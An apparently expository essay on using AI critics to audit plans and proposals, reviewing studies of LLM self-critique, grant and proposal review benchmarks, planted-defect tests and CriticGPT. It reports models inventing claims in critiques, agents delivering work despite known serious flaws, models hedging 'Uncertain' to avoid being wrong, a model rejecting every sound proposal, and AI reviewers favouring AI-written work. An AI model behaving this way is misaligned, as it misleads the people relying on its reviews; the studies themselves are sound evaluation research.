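| Switch the clinics | The new system holds every booking | No | The clinics work from the new system |
| Erase the old system | The new system holds every booking and has worked for a full clinic day | No | The old records are gone |

The check fails at the switch. If the director then freezes bookings for the weekend, the third row disappears and the switch becomes possible. But the check then fails at the erasure, because the new system has worked for only two hours on a Sunday evening.

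The checker found both defects only because someone had written down the right preconditions. If nobody had thought of the full clinic day, the repaired plan would have passed. AI critics could help by proposing preconditions for the director to approve. The check also misses the copying time because it treats every action as instantaneous. A checker that handles durations would still need someone to supply the network speed.

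Translating a plan from ordinary language into a formal one adds another source of error. *LexiCon* (2025) describes a checker that simulates a language model's plan and classifies it as invalid, valid but longer than necessary, or optimal. When the model words an action unexpectedly, the checker replaces it with the formal action whose spelling is closest, so it could check a slightly different plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate the plans, and a model checker, which searches the states a described system can reach, classifies them as valid, invalid or unknown. The paper reports the unknown results separately and warns that counting them as valid can make the method look more reliable than it is. Counting an audit's open findings as passes is the same mistake.

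### Rehearsals, records and forecasts

A rehearsal lets people measure what they would otherwise have to argue about. Suppose a technician copies a tenth of the hospital's records on Thursday and needs five hours. At that speed the full copy would take about 50 hours, four more than the plan allows, so the open finding becomes a confirmed defect. The estimate could still be off, because the network may be quieter at the weekend and the sample may contain fewer large files than the rest of the records.

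When a full rehearsal is impossible, a simulation can estimate the risk by combining several uncertain quantities. A program might draw a network speed and a number of interruptions from past measurements, calculate when the copy would finish, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 70 of the simulated copies finish too late, the estimated risk is 7%. This estimate is reliable only if the past measurements are typical of conditions this weekend.

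Records of similar projects are useful for forecasts that nobody can test in advance. If staff were unprepared after 6 of 20 comparable migrations, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for this one, and the director can adjust it for known differences, such as a longer training course. But the estimate depends on which migrations are counted as comparable. Perhaps only four of the 20 took place in hospitals, and four cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

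A critic can also state a probability and be scored on it later. The forecast has to be precise enough to score, for instance "fewer than nine of the ten receptionists will be able to book an appointment unaided on Monday at 08:00". The Brier score is a common choice. It is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a critic says 80% and at least nine receptionists can do so, the critic scores 0.64, while a director who said 30% scores 0.09. One result proves little, since a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, but scores become informative over many audits. If the director heeds the warning and adds training, however, nobody learns whether the original forecast was right.

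Scoring can begin while the plan is being carried out. In the method from *As Expected?* (2026), a model writes down what it expects from an action, compares that with what happened, and stops if they don't match. On 300 labelled comparisons, a small recent model, Qwen3.6-Flash, was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), which required it to interpret how objects or their relations had changed. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that generic checks often passed failed work, while stricter checks written for each step of the plan did so less often but sometimes rejected good work.

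The hospital can easily compare the number of bookings in the two systems on Sunday at 19:00. This check helps only because it happens before the erasure, since the same comparison at 21:00 would show the loss too late to prevent it.

### Language models as plan checkers

Two studies measured how well a language model can do the checker's job. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. GPT-4 wrote the plans and, under a separate prompt, judged each one and returned criticism until it approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the work to other puzzles, including Mystery Blocksworld, a version with disguised names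 in which a rule might be that "succumb" requires "pain". VAL supplied the correct verdicts in both studies.

| Test of GPT-4 | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2023 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 1 of 55 (2%) |
| Blocksworld, 2024 | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld, 2024 | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

The 84% in the top row covers only the last plan of each run, and a run ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. As a result, GPT-4 had approved 92 of the 100 plans counted, and the figure leaves out the invalid plans it correctly rejected in earlier rounds. This selection may explain much of the difference from the 2024 figure.

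The bottom row shows a critic that rejects nearly everything. Its accuracy was 79.6%, only slightly above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting all 500 plans. GPT-4's written criticism was also poor. Stechly and colleagues found that the model often made up claims about whether an action's preconditions were met.

These errors carried over into the plans. GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems alone, 55% with its own criticism and, in the 2023 study, 88% with criticism from VAL. On the obfuscated version, it solved 4% alone and none with its own criticism. When GPT-4 guessed up to 25 times without any criticism and VAL picked out a correct plan, this solved 72% of the Blocksworld problems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that a reliable verdict matters more than the content of the criticism. Their Blocksworld results partly contradict this, since GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems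 when told the first error in its plan, but 60% when told only that the plan was wrong.

Kambhampati and several of the same colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and outside checkers decide whether they work. For real-world tasks, Stechly and colleagues expect a plan to pass when a collection of partial critics agree, each judging only the criteria it has access to. At the hospital, one program might compare booking counts while another checks the staff rota. This is sound advice for anything a program can decide, but it leaves out objections that depend on forecasts or aims, which may be the ones the hospital wanted AI critics to raise.

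GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rates may not hold for current ones. The 2025 work on intrinsic self-critique, in which a model checks the preconditions of each action in turn, suggests that a better procedure also helps. But repairing a plan can introduce new errors. *VerifyLLM* (2025) tested ways of correcting household-style robot task plans written by very small models. One method, which revised a few steps at a time, added more than 13 superfluous actions per plan and put more steps in the wrong order than before. A panel that has the planner revise the plan should therefore check the revised version too.

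### Research proposals

Research proposals are more like the hospital plan than block puzzles are, because they are written in prose and leave much unsaid. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had a model extract the hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. Twelve models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The answer key, which was based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores and left out middling papers, labeled 641 proposals sound and 458 weak.

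The models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The "aggressive" prompt made refutation the default by telling the model to give a low rating unless the idea and the design were clearly strong and well justified.

| Model | Weak proposals approved, standard | Weak approved, aggressive | Sound proposals approved, standard | Sound approved, aggressive |
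|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 19.9% | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 27.8% | 97.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 0% | 74.6% | 0% |

Under the standard prompt, most models were far too lenient. This supports the usual argument for telling critics to refute by default, which didn't hold for the models that rejected correct mathematics and code. But the aggressive prompt was about as bad, because it rejected too many sound proposals. At the average rates, it stops about 248 weak proposals and rejects about 356 additional sound ones, or 1.4 sound proposals for each weak one. If only one proposal in ten were weak, it would reject about nine sound proposals for each weak one it stopped.

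The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score, a version of F1 that averages the results for weak and sound proposals, rose from 60.2% to 69.1%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, which made it useless as a filter. Even Opus did not get better at telling weak proposals from sound ones. Its sensitivity, calculated from the two pairs of rates, fell from about 1.3 to 1.0, so its score rose because an overly lenient threshold had become stricter.

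One weakness of the answer key is that the reviewers had read whole papers, including results the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The pattern was the same, with the models approving on average 64.8% of the weak proposals under the standard prompt and 32.5% of the sound ones under the aggressive prompt. The published scores also imply that these experts called 241 of the 327 proposals unsound, compared with 208 under the reviewers' labels. People may find more wrong with a study when they know less about it, but because only one expert judged each proposal, these experts may also just have been stricter.

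The models detected gross errors. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals by inserting experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, the number GPT-5.4 approved under the standard prompt fell from 77 to 1. Access to literature helped less, as an agent that looked up related work still approved about 66% of weak proposals at its most balanced setting. The models gave a single verdict on each proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how many of their individual objections were true.

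### Grant applications, business plans and safety cases

Planting defects in a proposal allows a more detailed test of its reviewers. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, altered six applications to a British research funder, planting problems in the budget, the timetable, the team's competence, the fit with the funder's call, the clarity and the expected impact. They compared a single review of the whole application, a separate review of each section, and a "Council of Personas" imitating a panel of experts. Reviewing by section detected the most defects. The council cost much more to run than the single review and did no better.

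Giving critics job titles is a risky way to build a panel, because a persona changes how a critic presents itself rather than what it reads closely. Assigning each critic a separate section does change what it reads closely. Section-by-section review could still fail the hospital, because a critic would see the lost bookings only by reading Friday's and Sunday's steps together. All the systems mostly missed problems of clarity, and people who read the feedback found it largely valid but more concerned with compliance than with the proposal as a whole. Six applications are too few to rank the methods for other kinds of plan.

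AI critics may also favour plans that an AI wrote. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) collected 32 anonymous one-page proposals for eight projects, with one proposal by a person and three by AI systems for each project. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals roughly a point higher, but human reviewers showed no such preference. If Claude drafts the hospital's plan and critics from any model family approve it, the director can't rely on their approval to judge how the plan compares with one a person would have written.

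The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a language model to screen grant applications but does not let it reject any on its own. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the model first scores the applications, and two human experts briefly review the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects an application without a full review only if the model scores it low and both experts also judge it weak. If the model wrongly flags an application, the experts spend some time checking it, but it can still get a full review.

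Anthropic suggests auditing business plans with a panel of an investor, a customer and a competitor, but reports no results. Many objections to such a plan will be forecasts, such as "customers won't pay this price", so agreement among the three critics would be weak evidence that an objection is correct. The company would learn more from a small trial sale.

Safety engineers have a more careful way to write down objections. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim, and a defeater is a reason to doubt that argument. The search for defeaters had lacked structure, so Gohar (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, then proposed a standard form for recording and managing each defeater,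 and tried it on safety cases from two fields.

At the hospital, the claim might be "no booking will disappear", with the Friday backup as evidence. The defeater is that the backup predates the weekend bookings. Stating the objection this way ties it to the claim it undermines, which makes it easier to check and harder to forget when the plan changes. Two case studies can illustrate the form, but we can't use them to estimate how many defects critics would miss with or without it.

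### Premises that no critic questions

All these critics start from the plan they receive, and some never check whether it addresses the right problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. Each agent did a whole study, from hypothesis to a review of its own report, and another AI agent looked for failures in all 800 runs.

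In one run, an agent studied how a historical dispute about heredity ended. It took its thesis, that the researchers' diagrams had settled the dispute, from a published paper. In its review, the agent admitted that it had not shown that the diagrams caused the outcome. It never asked whether it was merely repeating the paper, although it had listed rival explanations such as the authority of the institutions involved. An automatic grader gave the work full marks.

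In a second case, the agent knew the published method for diagnosing how batteries wear out but pursued its own question instead. Its review criticised a secondary result and missed that the study answered the wrong question.

Fei and colleagues found that the review lacked an adversarial perspective in 306 of the 800 runs (38%), while the reviewer invented errors in only 3. In 660 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the work without correcting it. These agents reviewed their own work without a panel, so the figures don't predict how separate critics told to refute would behave. The counts of 306 and 660 also depend on judging an agent's reasoning, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels of that kind.

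The hospital's critics could make a similar mistake by accepting that the move has to happen in one weekend. None of the lenses for data loss, recovery and timing covers that assumption. One critic could instead receive only the goals and the question "What would have to be true for this to be the right plan?" It might find that the clinics could move one at a time. The director would still choose between the two approaches.

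### The objection from incompleteness

Every plan leaves something out. The hospital's four-line plan doesn't mention who holds the passwords, what happens in a power cut or whether the building will be unlocked on Sunday, and adding those details would only raise more questions. Nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to succeed in the real world, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. If a critic counts each omission as an unresolved doubt, no plan can pass, and GPT-5.4 passed none of the 641 sound proposals.

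Defenders of refuting by default can reply that an omission is not in itself a defect. A finding counts against the plan only if the critic identifies which step fails, how it fails and what harm follows. Otherwise, it goes back to the planner as a question.

| What the critic reports | Step | Failure | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend bookings | Friday's backup | It misses later bookings | Patients arrive without an appointment | Defect |
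| No name beside the copy | The copy | None given | None given | Question |
| A power cut | The copy | It stops halfway | The clinics lack records on Monday | Defect in form only |

The rule works well for the first two rows. It also covers missing steps, since a critic can point to the place where the omission would cause harm. The rule is not enough for the power cut, because a fluent critic can supply a step, a failure and a consequence for almost any remote possibility, including the supplier's bankruptcy. The finding therefore still needs an estimate of probability and severity.

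None of the studies above tested this three-part rule. Ho and colleagues required a detailed justification before each verdict, and GPT-5.4 still rejected everything. Asking for reasons is evidently not enough, although their prompt did not ask the model to name a specific failure or allow it to return a question.

Turning gaps into questions creates the opposite danger, that a serious problem looks harmless. The question "How would the clinics return to the old system on Monday?" exposes a serious flaw if the planner answers that they couldn't. The runs in which agents described a flaw and then left it alone suggest that writing a question down does little to ensure that anyone resolves it. Some questions don't need an answer. The director can drop the question of who will start the copy if any of the hospital's technicians can do it. The question about the network's speed does need an answer,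 because a plausible one would change the plan.

The reply therefore works best when the default applies to a particular step instead of the whole plan. Friday's backup is harmless and can go ahead even if a dozen questions are unanswered. An unanswered question about the copy or the rollback should block the erasure on Sunday at 20:00, because an answer after that would come too late to help.

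## How to measure whether an audit works

A single audit can't show whether auditing works. If the panel objects to erasing the old system on Sunday and the director keeps it for another month, nobody learns whether erasing it would have done any harm. Someone has to run the panel on many pieces of work and compare its findings with an answer key. The answers can come from several sources, none of which gives a complete key.

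| Source of the answers | What the comparison measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | Recall on those defects | Natural defects, which may be subtler or of other kinds |
| Defects that people discovered later | Recall on natural defects | Defects that nobody has noticed yet |
| Human reviewers' comments | Agreement with those reviewers | True findings that the reviewers did not make |
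| Acceptance by outsiders, such as a merged fix | Precision | Defects that the critics missed |
| Sound controls | False alarms | Flaws in the controls themselves |

### Planting defects

Planting a defect means altering a piece of work and recording the change. In the hospital example, someone might delete the backup from the plan or move the erasure to Saturday. The share of planted defects that the critics report is an estimate of their recall.

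Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times turned up nothing new, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system raised the possibility of unreported measures. This matters for auditing plans, because their worst defects are often missing steps. A test that alters sentences but never deletes any would probably overstate recall.

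Recall also depends on how hard the planted defects are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, so he replaced it with subtler errors. When *FLAWS* (2025) extended its tests to papers outside machine learning, its filters kept only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had inserted and 32% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller batches, Parekh and colleagues found that Gemini caught nine of 12 absurd insertions but only six of 12 reversed claims, a gap that could be chance in so small a sample. A recall of 71% can therefore help someone choose between critics tested on the same defects, but it doesn't predict how many of the hospital's defects they would find.

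Removing the easy defects from a test can raise the share of items whose answer key is wrong. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of research proposals from published machine-learning papers. One proposal in each pair follows the paper, and the other contains a planted flaw that typically changes about 2% of the text. The researchers left out pairs that a group of models found easy. From a sample checked by people with graduate training, they estimate that 86% of the planted flaws are real and serious. Among the pairs that three strong models all got wrong, the share was only 66%. In the remaining third, the supposed flaw was doubtful or absent, so some of the models' apparent failures were mistakes in the answer key.

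For *LabCompiler* (2026), which includes a test on laboratory protocols, five biologists checked a fifth of the planted defects in each category. They asked whether the change had produced the intended kind of defect, whether the key gave the right location, whether the suggested correction restored a coherent protocol, and whether everything else was intact. Moving the hospital's erasure to Saturday would fail the last check, because it would also leave the clinics with no system for taking bookings until Sunday evening. A critic's report of that second problem might be counted as a false alarm.

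### Deciding what counts as a match

Someone also has to decide whether a finding describes the planted defect, and most researchers use another model for this. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes how such a model can wrongly credit a finding that is related to the defect but doesn't identify it. If the planted defect were the early erasure, "Sunday's schedule is tight" should not count as a match.

A critic that lists more problems has more chances to match a known error. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments and found 66 errors, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found 52. Anyone who reports recall should also report the number of comments.

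The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In *SciReview*, a test in which experts planted errors in research texts, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, averaging 62%. When a single false alarm disqualified the whole review, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. A hospital that checks every finding might prefer GPT-5.4, but one that acts on findings without checking them should prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

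### Comments and acceptance

Some tests use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. A critic then gets no credit for a true finding that no reviewer made, as could happen with the pull requests in Qiu and Gill's experiment. This may be a large problem, because *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found little overlap between the paragraphs that human reviewers and three AI systems had criticised in the same papers. Human comments alone can't show whether the AI systems were wrong or the reviewers had overlooked something.

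A finding is more likely to be true if outsiders accept it. When curl's maintainers fix a reported flaw, they have usually examined it closely. But their decisions don't show which flaws the critics missed, and a report that nobody has acted on may still be correct.

Being useful to outsiders is also different from being accurate. Google's Paper Assistant Tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers for authors preparing to submit to two computer-science conferences. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 857 survey respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual. Authors can apparently benefit from a review with many false findings, at least if they know the work well enough to dismiss those findings.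 The respondents may also have been more satisfied than the authors who didn't answer.

### Sound controls

To count false alarms, researchers need work that has been shown to have no serious defects. Publication doesn't show this. Litvak could not say how many of the models' several hundred other comments were false, because the ten papers had flaws of their own. For the same reason, some of the false alarms in Song's study of repeated reviews may have been real defects. A good outcome doesn't prove that a plan was sound either, since the hospital might lose no bookings simply because nobody called that weekend.

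Expert checking gives better controls. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. The marks matter because a critic can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, and a test that scores only the verdict would count this as a success. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models. But experts can confirm the answers to these questions, whereas an expert who reads the hospital's plan can only estimate whether the staff will be ready by Monday.

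Pairing each plan with a copy that has a planted defect, as *Tampered ML* does, reduces the problem of unnoticed flaws in the original. A flaw shared by both versions affects both results, so the difference between them still comes mainly from the planted defect. The original only has to be sounder than its copy. Pairs measure how well a critic tells the two versions apart, but an expert still has to judge each objection to the original to determine whether it is false.

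### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is still one of the most thoroughly evaluated critics. McAleese and colleagues trained it from a GPT-4 model to review short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained natural bugs that contractors had earlier noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The two sets had opposite weaknesses, since the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, while the natural ones were limited to bugs that a person had already caught.

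Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They agreed more about the known bug than about the other questions, which is a practical reason to plant defects.

The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. Its training probably contributed to the difference. Most of the training examples contained inserted bugs, and the model learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. An organisation that keeps adjusting its panel to catch more planted defects could likewise end up with a panel that performs better on planted defects than on natural ones.

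McAleese and colleagues also built a search procedure that trades thoroughness against false alarms. It makes the model quote a passage of the code and comment on it, tries several continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the quality score from a second model trained on the contractors' ratings, $n$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user chooses. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. The user can therefore adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which balance was best.

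In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft for their own review. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, though still more than purely human ones. The contractors in effect acted as verifiers by removing false alarms.

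These results concern the quality of reviews. The researchers also tested whether critiques help people make correct decisions. They gave contractors 20 minutes to work out which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them.

### Eighty-three papers with known errors

General-purpose models now review whole papers without CriticGPT's special training. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 83 papers containing 91 serious errors. All the errors had led to a correction or retraction, and the papers' authors had acknowledged them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

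The low precision probably makes o3 look worse than it was. Son and colleagues counted every finding outside their list as false, and 76 of the 83 papers had only one error on the list. The two percentages imply that o3 made around 315 findings, or about four per paper. Even if those findings had included all 91 listed errors, its precision would have been only 29%. Son and colleagues thought the models were very unlikely to have found real errors outside the list, but when Lovering and colleagues reviewed such extra findings in a similar test, most were genuine.

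The recall figure averages over very different tasks. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Hardly any of the 91 errors resembled a defect in a plan, and only two concerned the setup of an experiment.

In 2026 Jayaram and colleagues ran newer systems on 29 of the errors, all in proofs or equations from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single pass, and the Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model with much more computing, found 26 (89.7%). Their table prints these figures beside the older 21.1%, but the real improvement is smaller than the difference between them, because the older figure covers every kind of error and the new grader was more lenient about wording. They also measured only recall, so the number of false findings that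 came with the 26 true ones is unknown.

*Tampered ML* gives more informative results for plans. In one test, models saw both proposals in a pair, in both orders, and got credit only if they chose the sounder one both times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. But an auditor normally sees only one version of a plan. When models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the sounder one the higher score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often noticed the altered detail but excused it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed proposal because it was more specific.

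The best models of 2026 find many more errors than those of early 2025, but they are still far from reliable on single proposals. Few researchers have measured how many false alarms the models raise.

### An experiment on plans

To test a panel that refutes by default, experimenters could start with 120 unpublished plans like the hospital's, each with a written list of goals. Experts would check the plans and repair any serious defects. A second team would then copy each plan and plant one defect in the copy, such as a missing step, steps in the wrong order or a conflict with a goal. At least a third of the defects should be omissions. The experimenters would also need separate plans for adjusting the prompts, since a prompt tuned on the test plans would look better than it is.

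Half the audits use neutral instructions and half use hostile ones. Both sets contain the same goals, lenses and permission to report nothing. The hostile set adds only an order to refute the plan and a rule that unresolved doubts count against it.

An experiment on the number of critics gives each brief either to one critic with all the lenses in a single list or to several critics with one lens each. Both arrangements get the same computing budget, which the single critic can spend on longer reasoning or repeated reviews. Ebadian and colleagues found that more computing raised the accuracy of every model for which they varied the amount, so a panel with a larger budget could do better for that reason alone.

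This makes four conditions. With 120 plans in two versions, the experimenters run 960 audits, which would cost $2,880 at $3 each. The number of plans matters more than the cost because it affects whether the experiment can detect a difference between the briefs. Suppose 25% of the planted defects are caught only under the hostile brief, 10% only under the neutral brief, and 50% under both. Recall is then 75% for the hostile brief and 60% for the neutral one. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference with 120 defects, but would probably miss it with 30.

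The experimenters save each list of findings before and after verification. They can then compare the two versions to see what the verifier removed, without running a second set of audits.

**Expert judgement.** From each condition, the experimenters draw 100 findings that the verifier kept and 100 that it rejected, excluding any that match a planted defect. Someone rewrites the findings in a neutral tone. Two experts, who don't know which instruction produced each finding or what the verifier decided, then judge whether it is true, false or impossible to settle, and how serious it is. At ten minutes per finding, the experts need about 270 hours between them to judge 800 findings, which makes this the most expensive part of the experiment.

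Critics should also rank their findings by importance, so that the top three from a critic given a hostile instruction can be compared with the top three from a neutral critic. The hostile critic's top three should be better if the instruction makes it search more thoroughly, but will be no better if the instruction only makes it mention more doubts.

*Tampered ML* offers tentative evidence that an instruction can make a model better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the sound proposal in a pair more often when told that the other contained a flaw, and naming the kind of flaw helped further. Because the models had to choose one proposal, objecting more readily would not have helped them, which suggests that their discrimination improved. But the test used 896 pairs that at least one of three models, including these two, had previously got wrong,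 and some of those failures would have disappeared on a second attempt even without the hint. The hint was also always true, whereas a critic may be told to refute a sound plan.

### What to report

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall | Planted defects found, divided by all planted defects, with omissions shown separately |
| False alarms per sound plan | False findings on the unaltered plans, divided by the number of those plans |
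| Plans refuted | The share of altered plans and the share of unaltered plans that the panel refutes |
| Real defects lost in verification | True findings that the verifier rejected, divided by all true findings before verification |
| Open findings per plan | Findings that neither the verifier nor the experts could settle, divided by the number of plans |
| Cost per true finding | Computing and people's time, divided by the number of different true findings |
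| Improvement | How often experts prefer the revised plan to the original |

Open findings, which the audit neither confirms nor refutes, need their own row in the results table. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested groups of AI agents that propose, criticise and try to falsify scientific claims. The groups missed many more true claims than before because the models answered "Uncertain" to avoid being wrong. A score that counts these answers as refutations, or ignores them, would hide this behaviour.

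The number of false alarms per sound plan is a better measure than precision, because precision drops when fewer of the plans are flawed, even if the critics are no worse.

The cost of an audit should include the time people spend reading its comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about four cents of computing per planted error found, while the commercial service Refine.ink cost $8.77, roughly 200 times as much. But GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments and Refine.ink 305. If someone who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes on each comment, the total per planted error found rises to about $14 for GPT-5.5 and $19 for Refine.ink. A critic that is cheap to run can cost more overall than an expensive one if it writes too many comments.

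The last quantity matters most to the hospital. To measure it, one group of planners revises the plans using the panel's report, while another group spends the same time revising them without it. Without the second group, the experimenters might credit the audit with improvements that any second look would bring. Experts then compare the revised plans and look for new defects, without knowing which group produced which version. In a similar situation, McAleese and colleagues would ideally have compared models trained with and without CriticGPT's help, but this was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

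### What researchers have already tested

Existing studies cover most parts of this experiment separately, though often on other material.

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing study | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paired versions | Ebadian and colleagues, on research proposals | Models choose or score but don't list their findings |
| Neutral and hostile instructions | Ho and colleagues, on research proposals | One verdict per proposal, with no check of individual objections |
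| One critic against several | Thorne and colleagues, on grant applications | The council cost much more than the single review |
| Effect of verification | Fox and colleagues, on medical notes | The work under review was not a plan |
| Blind judgement of findings | McAleese and colleagues, on code | Short programs and critics from 2024 |
| Better work after criticism | Stechly and colleagues, on block puzzles | Formal rules settle every question |

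The largest gap is in the last row. Nobody in these studies gave a planner a hostile panel's findings and then checked, in a blind comparison, whether a plan written in ordinary prose had improved.

A hospital can run a much smaller trial before it relies on a panel. Someone takes five old plans that the staff know well, plants a defect in a copy of each, and gives the panel all ten versions in random order. If the panel refutes all ten, its verdict is useless as a filter, although some of its findings may be worth reading. If it finds all five planted defects, the result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a panel that finds only 55% of such defects on average would find all five about one time in 20.
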